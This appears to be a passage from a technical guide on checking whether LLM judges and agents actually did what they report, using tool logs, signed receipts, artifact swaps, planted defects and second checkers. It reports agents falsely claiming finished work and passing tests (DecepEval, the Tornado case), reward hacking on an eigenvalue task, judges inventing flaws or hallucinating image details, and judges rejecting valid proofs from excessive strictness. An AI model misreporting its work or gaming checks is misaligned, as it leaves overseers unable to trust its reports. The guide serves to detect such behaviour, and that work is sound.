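The solver caught six of the agent's eight wrong answers, but its rules are strict and lean heavily towards "not equivalent". For example, it treats two functions with different names as different, whatever they do. In all six mistakes it caught, the agent had wrongly called the code equivalent, so a program that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six. That program would also have rejected six of the agent's correct answers, while the solver rejected three, so the solver's analysis was of some use.

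One of the three correct answers the method rejected was about a pair in which a programmer had replaced a `switch` statement with equivalent `if` statements. The agent made the two mistakes the method missed because it hadn't opened all the relevant code, and the solver didn't catch them because it worked from the same incomplete material. The researchers picked the 20 pairs by hand and chose 15 of them because the method could represent them fully, so it would probably do worse on ordinary code reviews.

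*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, a system that tests a model's assumptions more directly. An analysis program had warned of possible bugs in Android drivers, but many of the warnings were false alarms. A language model writes code that supplies context the analysis lacked, such as the range of values an input can take. Validation can reject that code if the model invented the range, and the analysis program decides whether the warning stands. Methods that let the model decide instead often removed more false alarms, but they also threw out confirmed bugs with every model in the study. For a developer filtering a judge's complaints, losing real bugs may well be worse than reading a few false alarms.

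### Reading the state of a program

Judges also assess agents that operate ordinary desktop software, where the artifact may be a spreadsheet instead of code. A typical claim might be "the agent entered the total in cell B2", which a program can check by opening the saved file and reading the cell.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides checking programs for 33 desktop applications. Each program reads the application's data from whichever source is most reliable, such as a saved document, a browser's debugging interface or a settings database. Each task has an average of about seven conditions, which the program tests after the agent finishes.

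To compare this with an LLM judge, the researchers had people assess 120 finished tasks. The LLM judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, chose the steps most likely to contain evidence and looked at the screenshots from those steps. It could request more screenshots.

| | Agreed with people on the whole task | Agreed on single conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Checking programs | 113 of 120 (94%) | 97.3% |
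| LLM judge | 95 of 120 (79%) | 92.2% |

The gap is wider for whole tasks because one wrong decision about a condition can change the result for the task.

Wei and colleagues think the judge fell short mainly because screenshots can hide what the agent did. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the result looks nearly the same on screen. An edit may be inside a partly closed panel, and the output of a long command may have scrolled out of view. The checking programs read the stored values, so they avoid these problems. The comparison therefore partly reflects the judge's more limited access to information. A judge that could also open the spreadsheet's data might close some of the gap, as judges did in other studies when researchers gave them the missing source.

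The checking programs needed a lot of repair to do this well. On 450 simple practice tasks, they disagreed with an LLM evaluator 159 times. The researchers traced 76 of those disagreements to faults in the checks, typically wrong assumptions about how an application stores its data. An automatic process fixed 68 of the 76. On the 120 tasks that people had assessed, the repairs raised the programs' agreement from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before the repairs, the programs were only about six percentage points ahead of the LLM judge, and disagreements with a language model revealed most of their known faults. A disagreement between a program and a judge is therefore worth investigating before deciding which is wrong.

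The researchers left 17 tasks out of the benchmark because they included conditions that a program can't reliably check. In a diagram, for instance, a program can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to tell whether it appears to connect the right two boxes. The 94% therefore applies only to tasks suited to checking by program.

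## Testing whether the judge inspected the artifact

To check record C1, the judge's claim that it ran the tests, the developer needs evidence of what the judge did, because checks on the file can't show this. The evidence can come from the tool log or from changing the artifact in a way the judge would notice only by inspecting it.

### Comparing the report with the tool log

For the review of `inventory.py`, the log's only entry might look like this:

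```json
{"step": 1, "tool": "read_file", "path": "inventory.py",
 "lines": [1, 29], "ok": true}
```

A checker searches the log for an entry that matches each action the judge reports in type, target and result. In C1, the judge reports a test run, but the log contains no commands, so the log contradicts C1.

The match has to be close, because many entries look relevant but don't support the claim.

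| What the judge reports | What the log must contain | An entry that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| "I read the whole file" | Reads that cover lines 1–29 | A read of lines 1–22 |
| "I ran the tests" | A command that ran at least one test | `pytest --collect-only`, which lists tests without running them |
| "All tests pass" | A successful test run on the current files | A successful run before the latest change |
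| "Nothing else calls `find_item`" | A search of the whole project | A search of one folder |

The lines a judge read also matter for claims that don't mention an action. Claim D, "No function validates its input", covers the whole file, so reading only lines 1–22 would leave it unchecked. Claim E depends only on `load_items`, so reading lines 10–16 would be enough to check it.

A missing entry contradicts a claim only if the software would have logged the action. If the judge can also use a command line that the software doesn't monitor, it could run the tests without leaving an entry, so C1 would be unverifiable rather than false.

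### Signed records of tool calls

The software that runs the tools has to write the log. A judge can make up "pytest: 12 passed" as easily as it can make up claim C, so a log it writes itself is no better evidence than its report. Some recent designs also sign each entry so that forgery or alteration can be detected.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS. When a model requests a tool, the software runs it and stores a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and hashes of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key $k$ that the model never sees:

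$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC}(k,\ \text{id} \mid \text{tool} \mid h_{\text{in}} \mid h_{\text{out}} \mid \text{time})$$

HMAC is a standard function that computes a short code from a key and a message, and $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the hashes. Without the key, the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. The formula doesn't cover the number of results, though Basu says changing this number would invalidate the signature. A developer who copies the design should sign that number too.

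The model then labels each of its claims, for example as direct tool output or inference, and cites the receipt it is based on. A program checks that the receipt records three results if the model claims to have found three emails, or zero if it claims to have found none.

Basu tested this on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 clean ones. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search found nothing and 87.6% of wrong counts, and it wrongly flagged 4% of clean responses. It caught fewer cases (82.3%) in which a model presented an inference as tool output, partly because it relies on the model to label inferences accurately.

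Basu planted the kinds of error that receipts are designed to expose, and real errors may be subtler. The reported overall detection rate is 91%, but the six error types were equally common and their detection rates average only 87%.

A signature is less useful if the model can access the key. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts a separate program between the model and its tools, and only that program holds the key. The program distinguishes calls that succeeded, failed, were rejected by the tool before running, or crashed partway. Only a successful call can support a claim of success. These distinctions matter for C because a log entry for `pytest` might record a command that never started.

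Maxwell also added a small language model to the system to find claims about actions in a reply, and a program then compares those claims with the receipts. Recognising what a sentence claims is much harder than matching it to the receipts. In a live test with deliberate tool failures, the system caught 25 of 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of 34 honest ones. Seven of these false alarms were admissions of failure in the form "attempted X, but failed", and the other six involved tools with unfamiliar names.

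An accurate log and an accurate quotation can still mislead if they come from different runs. For example, a judge might test an old version of `inventory.py` and report the result as if it applied to the new one. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) uses one hash to link the claim as it appears in the answer, the source passage, the events that led to the answer and the version of the source.

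The checker detected 1,275 of 1,280 test substitutions, such as moving a claim to another run's receipt. For claims moved between receipts, a citation and a separate log caught only 18% of the substitutions. Adding a shared run number raised the rate to 23%, while the combined hash caught 99%.

The combined hash shows that the records belong together, but it doesn't show that the source supports the claim. Hu and colleagues damaged each of 16 valid receipts in nine ways, and the checker rejected all 144 damaged versions. But it accepted all 16 false claims that they had written to share words with the source, because its test of support required only half of a claim's words to appear there. "Quantity must be negative" would pass that test against line 27 of `inventory.py`, which contains "quantity must not be negative". The whole design also assumes that the software recording the events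 does not falsify them.

### Reports compared with code changes

*DecepEval* measures how often agents' reports conflict with such records. It has 1,532 pairs of tasks from 28 professional fields. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts and tools, but one adds pressure, a reward, an opportunity to avoid detection or a conflict between goals.

For coding tasks, an LLM judge compares the agent's final report with the original and final code, the exact changes, the tool log and the test results the agent saw. The judge also gets the results of hidden checks, which the evaluator runs after the agent finishes. It calls a report deceptive only if the agent had already received evidence against it. An agent that accurately reports passing the visible tests isn't deceptive just because it fails a hidden one. Claiming a test run that isn't in the log, which is the fault in C1, can count as deception.

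In one case, the agent worked on a function that had two branches swapped, taken from the Python web framework Tornado. It diagnosed the fault correctly but left the file unchanged, then reported that it had finished the implementation and that all tests had passed. Comparing the report with the actual changes exposed the discrepancy. The test results alone wouldn't have, because the visible tests didn't cover the faulty case.

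The table gives the average share of deceptive reports across nine models.

| Task type | Neutral version | Version with an inducement | Range across models with an inducement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 9.8% | 51.3% | 27.1–80.6% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% | 10.7–68.1% |
| Long tasks | 31.3% | 87.0% | 47.8–99.6% |

Some inducements nearly ask for the false report. One reads, "Users can't review the files; just return the download location." Another tells the agent to mark a ticket as completed. The higher rates therefore partly reflect the agent's obedience, and the rates under neutral prompts are probably a better guide to ordinary use. An LLM judge assigned the labels, though it agreed with people on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

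*DecepEval* tests agents doing tasks, not judges, and an agent has more to gain than a judge from hiding a failure. But the agents made false claims about their own work even in the neutral tasks, and C1 is a claim about the judge's own work, so the log is worth checking even when nobody has pressured the judge.

### Withholding the artifact

A log can show that a judge opened a file, but not that the contents shaped its verdict. A passive judge receives the file in its prompt, so there may be no log entry to check. In both cases, a developer can change what the judge receives and see whether its report changes.

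The simplest test is to remove the artifact. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark prompts, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

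Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose several kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without being given any image. It invented diseases more often than normal results. A code judge could have a similar bias towards familiar faults such as SQL injection, though this experiment doesn't test that.

Correct answers didn't show that a model had used the image. Asadi and colleagues found that four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy across six benchmarks without the images. They also trained a small text-only model on a public set of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions evidently revealed many of the answers.

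To test a code judge, a developer could send the usual review prompt with an empty `inventory.py`. A judge that reads the file should report that it is empty. If the judge reports a SQL problem on line 21, it must have based that claim on the prompt, the file name or general knowledge. The developer shouldn't warn the judge that the file is empty. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to guess without the image, it was less accurate than when they left the image out without telling it, so a warned judge may behave differently.

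It is harder to tell whether a judge used a file it received. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. If the model still describes an image when there isn't one, its original answer is suspect. This is only indirect evidence, because a model might guess a detail correctly without the image but read it from the image when it has one.

### Swapping the file or changing one fact

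A judge that recognises an empty file may still not inspect a full one closely. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models not to answer when the image was missing or wrong. After training, the models no longer described blank images, but they still sometimes answered when the wrong image came from the same field as the right one. The training also made them refuse to answer for some valid images.

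A useful swap therefore needs a plausible substitute. A developer could replace `inventory.py` with another short Python module that also uses a database, and leave the prompt unchanged. The judge's report should then describe the functions in the new module. If the report mentions `load_items`, which the new module lacks, the judge is working from something other than the file.

An even more precise test is to change only one fact. Here are some edits to `inventory.py` and the effect each should have on a report that answers the same questions.

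| Edit | What should change in the report |
|---|---|
| Add a docstring to `add_stock` | Functions without docstrings: from two to one |
| Join `name` into the query on line 21 | SQL injection: from absent to present |
| Delete lines 26 and 27 | Negative quantities: from rejected to accepted |
| Open the file in a `with` block | File left open after an error: from yes to no |
| Rename the variable `handle` throughout `load_items` | Nothing of substance |

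In the label experiments described earlier, a change that should have made no difference altered the verdict. This test checks for the opposite error, in which the facts change but the report stays the same.

Each version needs several runs, because a model's output varies even on the same input. Suppose a judge reviews the safe and unsafe versions of line 21 ten times each and reports SQL injection nine times for both. It is nearly always right about the unsafe version, but changing the line has no visible effect on what it reports. If it instead reported SQL injection once for the safe version and nine times for the unsafe one, it would clearly be responding to the difference.

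The developer should confirm each edit with a parser or a test before using it. If an edit names the problem, for example in a comment reading "unsafe query", the judge may repeat the comment without understanding the code. These experiments measure how a judge usually behaves, so they can't prove that the file influenced a particular report. Combining them with the log gives better evidence about a single report, but not proof.

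### Planting known defects

A developer can also plant defects in the artifact and count how many the judge finds, which estimates the judge's recall. Planting false claims in a report tests the checker instead.

Suppose a developer puts one defect in each of ten otherwise sound files and the judge finds eight. The observed recall is 80%, but ten files are too few to pin down the true rate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share $\hat p$ from $n$ cases, its ends are

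$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 10$, the interval runs from 49% to 94%. The judge might find nearly all defects of this kind or only about half. Finding 80 out of 100 would narrow the interval to 71–87%. Maxwell uses the same method, and even the 25 out of 26 catches in the live test leave a range of 81% to 99%.

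The formula treats the cases as independent. Ten defects in one long file would give less information than ten in separate files, because a judge that stopped reading halfway would miss every defect in the second half.

The judge should get credit for finding a planted defect only if it identifies the right place and the right fault. The developer also needs clean copies of the same files, because a judge that warns of SQL injection in every file will find every planted injection flaw, and the developer can't tell without clean copies that it isn't reading the queries. If the log records which lines the judge read, the developer can also check whether they included the defect. If they didn't, the judge probably guessed.

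Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones, especially if a developer picks textbook mistakes. The result applies to the kinds of defect tested, and the interval doesn't account for any difference between those and defects in real code.

### Verdicts with evidence that others can rerun

These tests look for signs that a judge inspected something. Developers can also build a judge that saves its checks so that others can repeat them. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for assessing AI agents' completed work. It gives language models six roles, but an ordinary program computes the verdict.

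One model first turns the agent's record into a graph of claims, before anyone has run a check that could influence the choice. Another turns each claim into obligations, which are conditions that must hold for the claim to be true. For C2, the claim that all the tests pass, an obligation might look like this:

- **Condition:** the test command runs at least one test on the delivered files, and none fail.
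- **Evidence:** the delivered files themselves, not the agent's record of an earlier run.
- **Severity:** the condition must hold for the work to be acceptable.

The model that writes the obligations for the final result receives the task but not the agent's account of its work, so the agent cannot replace the task with an easier one, such as passing only the supplied tests. A critic then looks for bad results that would satisfy the obligations and good results that would fail them.

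For each remaining obligation, one model proposes a procedure, another runs it and a third reviews the outcome. The system saves the procedure and its output in a certificate, and the program combines the outcomes into a verdict ranging from "verified" to "refuted". A crash or an unavailable tool never counts as support. If the only evidence for the final result is the agent's own record, the verdict is "unverified".

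Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They used 445 recorded attempts, five for each of 89 tasks, and asked whether the system ranked a successful attempt first. In 53 tasks, the five attempts had all passed or all failed, so it made no difference which one the system ranked first.

| Method | All 89 tasks | 36 tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
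| Certificates | 80 | 30 |
| Scores from the same model, based on the transcript | 74 | 24 |
| Best reported scoring method, with a different model | about 78 | about 28 |

The certificates' lead over the best scoring method is only about two tasks, which could easily be chance. The tie rule may also have helped them. A task got credit if any of the attempts tied for first place had passed, and ties are more likely with a few verdict levels than with fine-grained scores. The certificates also take far longer, at tens of minutes per attempt compared with seconds per comparison for the scoring method.

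The stronger argument for certificates is that people can inspect them. In one case, the task was to compute the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of a matrix $A$, and its eigenvector $v$, faster than a reference program. The answer had to pass a standard numerical test of $Av \approx \lambda v$. The benchmark gave one attempt full marks, but the system refuted it.

For a two-by-two matrix with top row $a, b$, the attempt used the eigenvector $[b,\ \lambda - a]$. This formula is correct in exact arithmetic. After trying 4,083 matrices, the system found one with $a$ near $-5.4 \times 10^{23}$ where the formula fails. Numbers that large are stored about 67 million apart, so the computer rounded $\lambda$ to exactly $a$ and calculated $\lambda - a$ as zero. After scaling, the eigenvector became $[-1, 0]$. The second entry of $Av$ was then 0.53 and that of $\lambda v$ was 0, which breaks the stated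 condition.

The benchmark missed this because its correctness tests reused a single random matrix for each size. Its speed test generated 100 more per size but never checked the answers. The certificate includes the exact matrix, so anyone can rerun the calculation without trusting the judge's account. Sun and colleagues call the attempt reward hacking, meaning it exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. That term may be a little strong for a rounding error, but the agent left the faulty method in place even though its own stress test had also found a failure on a two-by-two matrix.

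The system also makes mistakes. It rejected one successful attempt for importing Python's standard `sys` module because it read the task's list of three other libraries too literally. In another task, the agent had to find the document fifth most similar to a query. The system accepted a wrong answer after comparing it with the agent's own ranking, which contained the same mistake. A stronger model avoided that error, but in a database-recovery task both models accepted a result after checking it against the database the agent had repaired. Repeating such a check gives the same wrong answer because the evidence comes from the work under review.

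## Using a second model or a person to check claims

Some claims refer to a definite place in the artifact, but no program can test them. One example is claim D, "No function validates its input". A parser can list every `if` statement in `inventory.py`, but it can't determine whether an `if` statement validates input. That takes a reader who understands the code, either a second model or a person.

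A developer could give a second model claim D and the whole file, and ask for a line that contradicts the claim. A good answer would be line 26, `if quantity < 0:`, in `add_stock`. The second model can hallucinate too, so a program should confirm that line 26 matches the quote. The developer then only has to judge whether that line counts as validation.

### HalluJudge

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues built HalluJudge to check comments from Atlassian's automatic code reviewer. It gives a language model one review comment and the code change the comment is about. The model scores the comment from 0 (the change supports every claim) to 4 (the change supports none of the claims or contradicts them) and explains its score.

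The false SQL injection warning described earlier, about a change that made one call asynchronous, would be hard to check with a simple program. A search for "SQL" would find nothing in the change, but it would also find nothing in line 21 of `inventory.py`, which does contain a query. The checker has to understand what the changed lines do. Even then, it can establish only that the change doesn't support the warning, because it can't see inside the function being called, which might build an unsafe query.

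In another case, a reviewer model recommended calling `isPresent()` on the result of `getHeader`. `isPresent()` belongs to Java's `Optional` type, a wrapper for a value that may be missing. HalluJudge detected the error from a few lines of the changed code, which call `.length()` directly on the same result. Text has a length and an `Optional` doesn't, so the result had to be text, and the recommended code wouldn't compile. A compiler could also have caught the error if given the whole project.

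The researchers compared four prompts:

- **Direct:** the model gets the definition of a hallucinated comment and the scale.
- **Few-shot:** the prompt adds five examples, one for each score.
- **Multi-step:** the model traces each claim to particular lines, looks for conflicts and considers whether the change gives enough context.
- **Tree of thoughts:** the model argues that the change supports the comment, then argues the opposite. It also matches each sentence to lines of code and lists anything that would need outside information, then weighs the results.

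The prompts were tested on the 143 hand-labelled comments described earlier, which three models had written about 97 code changes. Two researchers labelled every comment, and a third settled their disagreements. The table uses F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Prompt | Gemini 3: precision | Recall | F1 | GPT-5.1: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
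| Tree of thoughts | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Direct | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Multi-step | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Few-shot | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The researchers define recall as the share of hallucinated comments that the checker flags, but the figures don't fit that definition. Catching 27 of the 32 hallucinated comments would give a recall of 0.84, and catching 28 would give 0.88, so a single run can't produce 0.85. The bottom right figure is also incorrect, because a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.64 give an F1 of 0.69, not 0.67.

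Every row does fit a different calculation, which computes each measure separately for the hallucinated and the sound comments, then averages the two results, weighted by the number of comments in each group. Recall averaged this way is the share of all comments that the checker labels correctly, so the best version labeled 85% of them correctly. A checker that never flagged anything would label 78% correctly, because 111 of the 143 comments were sound, and its weighted F1 would be 0.68.

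If the researchers did use this average, the rounded figures imply that the best version caught between 18 and 23 of the 32 hallucinated comments, and that between 64% and 72% of its flags were correct. That could still be useful for deciding which comments to look at first, but it would miss at least nine of the 32, far more than a recall of 0.85 suggests.

The abstract also reports an average cost of $0.009 per check alongside the F1 of 0.85, but the two figures come from different prompts. With Gemini 3, the direct prompt cost $0.009 and scored 0.82, while tree of thoughts cost about $0.014. With GPT-5.1, the direct prompt cost $0.004 and tree of thoughts about $0.011. Checking the 40,000 comments that Atlassian's reviewer generates each month would cost about $360 with the direct Gemini prompt and $560 with tree of thoughts, so price is hardly an obstacle.

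### A checker that doesn't write text

A much smaller kind of model, called an entailment model, can do some of this work. It estimates whether one text makes another true. Kumar and colleagues built a judge that uses an entailment model and generates no text. It runs the model on the sentences of the source and the claims in an answer, then combines the results into a graph whose links show which sentences support or conflict with which claims. The judge counts certain patterns in the graph as errors and lists the sentences and probabilities behind each one.

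The researchers compared the graph with an LLM judge that had the same source, using 390 of the RAGTruth answers.

| | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 92.7% | 5.6 |
| LLM judge | 91.5% | 7.5 |

The graph did better on answers that describe structured data, and the LLM did better on answers to questions. The gap in false positives may exist partly because the researchers again counted any error that the LLM flagged in at least one of three runs. Neither method's output is good enough to use unfiltered, since even the graph flagged more than five errors in an answer that had none.

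The graph matters more than the entailment model inside it. When used on single pairs of texts, the model found only 64% of the marked errors. It gave claims with errors nearly the same probability of being entailed by the source as claims without errors, with medians of 0.986 and 0.995.

The method fails when a text paraphrases its source. On 200 pairs of summaries, the graph flagged 96% of the hallucinated ones and 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522, barely above chance. On LLM-AggreFact, it scored 0.621, while LLM judges with the same kind of evidence scored 0.775 to 0.795.

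A report on code consists almost entirely of paraphrase. For example, the sentence "`add_stock` rejects negative quantities" shares few words with `if quantity < 0:`, the line that makes it true. An entailment model trained on ordinary prose would probably classify many true claims about code as unsupported, though Kumar and colleagues didn't test it on code.

### Meta-verification in training

Checking a finished report doesn't stop the judge from inventing the same flaws next time, so DeepSeek put a checker into the judge's training. As described earlier, DeepSeek's first reward did not depend on the reasons the judge gave.

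To close this gap, Shao and colleagues had mathematical experts grade the judge's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades from the problem, the proof and the analysis. Its grade then became part of the judge's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

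Suppose experts scored a proof 0 because one step divides by a quantity that may be zero. The table shows how three analyses might fare, assuming each has the required format and the meta-verifier grades it sensibly.

| The judge's analysis | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0 and identifies the division | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores 0 and reports a gap that doesn't exist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
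| Scores 0.5 and calls the division a minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Because the reward multiplies its terms, a correct score can't offset an invented flaw. If it added them instead, the second analysis would still get some reward.

On proofs set aside for validation, the average grade of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier gave these grades, and the judge had been trained to get high grades from it. The judge may have invented fewer flaws, or it may have learned to describe invented flaws in ways the meta-verifier tends to accept. New grades from the experts would distinguish between these explanations. Because 0.96 is an average grade, it doesn't mean that 4% of the analyses contain an invented flaw.

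*CAPE* (Ball, 2025), a proposal from the company Superficial Labs for training models to follow explicit requirements, uses the same product of rewards. It also describes a filter that scores each reported issue separately and keeps only those above a threshold. This suits a mixed report better than a single grade, which can't separate one issue from another. A good filter would drop B and keep E in the report on `inventory.py`.

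Ball reports that meta-verification greatly reduces invented issues, but he does not give a test set, a sample size or the source of the labels, so his report is weak evidence that the filter works. He recommends adding human review when the stakes are high and the property depends on meaning.

### Judges scored against experts' reasons

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the independent standard that DeepSeek's figure lacks. It collects 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the errors in each proof, separating fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. They checked every proof to the end because a trivial slip often comes before the fatal error.

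The researchers then asked 11 models to judge the proofs and explain their verdicts. They scored each model first on its verdict alone, then on whether its explanation and the location of the error also matched the experts' analysis. A language model made this comparison and agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The table gives the results for five of the judges.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons |
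|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave satisfactory reasons for only 55.1% of all the invalid proofs, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with reasons that didn't match the experts'. Across all 11 models, the share was about a fifth. Some of these explanations were probably incomplete rather than invented, so these shares overstate how often a judge makes up a flaw to support a correct verdict. Even so, they are among the few direct measurements of how often judges give wrong reasons for a correct verdict.

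The strictest judges also rejected valid work. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or unusual notation as a real error. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely did this, but it accepted most of the invalid proofs. A developer choosing a checker has to decide which mistake is worse, because a strict checker will reject true complaints like E and a lenient one will accept invented ones like B.

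Kong and colleagues also trained their own judge and tested whether rewarding its reasons helps. Starting from the same model, they rewarded one version only for correct verdicts and another for both correct verdicts and its reasons.

| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |

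These percentages are based on experts' verdicts, so a judge can't raise them just by writing reasons that a meta-verifier scores highly. But the test had only 94 proofs, and the last two rows differ by only a few proofs. The test also measured only verdicts, so it doesn't show how much the reasons improved. The reward was more reliable than DeepSeek's because the model that graded the reasons could compare them with an expert's analysis of the same proof.

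### Errors that two models share

The main objection to a second model is that it may make the same mistakes as the first. Let $J$ mean that the judge makes a false claim and $C$ mean that the checker passes it. The share of claims that are false and get through is

$$P(J \text{ and } C) = P(J) \cdot P(C \mid J)$$

A developer who tests a checker on false claims from other sources may get a misleading estimate of how often it will pass the judge's own false claims. Suppose 20 of a judge's 100 claims are false, and the checker missed 10% of the false claims that the developer planted in a test. The developer would expect two of the judge's false claims to get through. But if both models have learned to associate database code with SQL injection, the checker might miss 40% of the judge's false claims, and eight would get through.

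Repeated passes of the same checker can make many of the same mistakes. Kong and colleagues' final system accepts a proof only if all eight separate passes of their trained judge accept it. A single pass accepted 23% of invalid proofs. If the passes erred independently, all eight would accept an invalid proof with probability $0.23^8$, or about 8 times in a million. The system actually accepted 15% of them. When one pass missed an error, the other seven also missed it about two-thirds of the time.

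Combining different prompts for the same model doesn't seem to help much either. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues averaged the scores from their four prompts and got an F1 of 0.81 with Gemini 3, lower than the 0.85 from the tree-of-thoughts prompt alone. The average for GPT-5.1 was also below its best single prompt. Apparently the four prompts led to errors on many of the same comments, or the weaker prompts made the average less accurate.

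Using a different company's model should help more, but there is little evidence for this. Kong and colleagues compared the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 and a smaller Chinese model, Intern-S2-Preview, had accepted. Faulty reasoning was the problem in 66% of GPT-5.5's cases and 61% of Intern-S2-Preview's. Faulty structure, such as an incomplete argument, was the problem in 22% and 24%, respectively.

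The two models seem to miss similar kinds of errors, but they could have missed different proofs. If most of the invalid proofs contain faulty reasoning, then most of the proofs that any two judges miss will contain it too. Estimating $P(C \mid J)$ requires the number of proofs that both models missed, which the researchers don't report.

HalluJudge could also have tested whether GPT-5.1 is more lenient towards GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 wrote the comments, and GPT-5.1 was one of the checkers. But the paper reports only combined results for the three writers.

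A separate check can help even when the checking model is closely related to the one that made the claim. Shao and colleagues found that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when their separate judge easily found flaws. They had trained the proof writer from a copy of that judge, so the two models had much in common.

When a program can measure the result, using one avoids the problem of two judges sharing the same errors. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues had a program score the revised answers in the experiments described earlier. A second judge that shared the first one's errors would have counted changes made to satisfy false complaints as improvements.

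### Confirming a flaw and finding one

Shao and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that reviewing a reported problem is easier than finding one from scratch, and that models need fewer examples to learn how to review. They base both points on their experience of labelling proofs with a model's help.

The argument makes sense for claims that name a location. A judge has to follow every step of a long proof to find a flaw, but to check a reported flaw, it may need only that step and whatever the step relies on. Claim B likewise names line 21. The judge had to review all 29 lines and may have written "SQL injection" out of habit, while the checker only has to answer one question about one line. The checker could get this right even if it were the same model as the judge.

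Checking a claim saves less work when the claim is that something is absent. A single line can refute a false claim of this kind, but the checker has to read the whole file to confirm a true one. If a judge reports that it found no problems, checking that statement means doing the review again.

Shao and colleagues used the difference between the two tasks to label new proofs automatically:

1. The judge analyses each proof $n$ times.
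2. If an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier assesses it $m$ times, and the analysis counts as valid if a majority of these assessments confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, the proof receives a 1. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

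Repeating the search raises the chance of finding a real flaw, and the vote removes invented ones. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure.

Shared errors are still a danger because one trained model can do both the judging and the meta-verification. If that model can't detect a certain kind of flaw, none of the $n$ analyses will report it. Confirming a flaw may be easy, but meta-verification only checks flaws that have been reported, so the proof will receive a 1. The faulty proof then becomes training data for the next judge, labelled as correct.

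Confirming a stated flaw can also be hard. HalluJudge only had to assess comments that another model had written about changes averaging 52 lines, and its best version still seems to have missed at least nine of the 32 hallucinated comments. A plausible complaint may lead the checker to look for reasons to agree. The tree-of-thoughts prompt counters this by making the model argue both sides. This may be why it scored highest with both models, though it beat the direct prompt by only 0.03 and 0.01.

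To test directly whether a model is better at checking a reported flaw than at finding one itself, researchers could give it the same flawed proofs twice, once with the flaw pointed out and once without. They would also need to report some made-up flaws, because a model that agrees with every complaint would confirm all the real flaws without checking them.

### People as checkers

People and models can do better together than either does alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented some. Teams of a person and the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

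This result supports having a person review a judge's complaints before anyone acts on them. However, it is two years old, and both the models and the code they write have changed a great deal since. A person can reject an invented bug only if they understand the code well enough to see that the bug isn't there.

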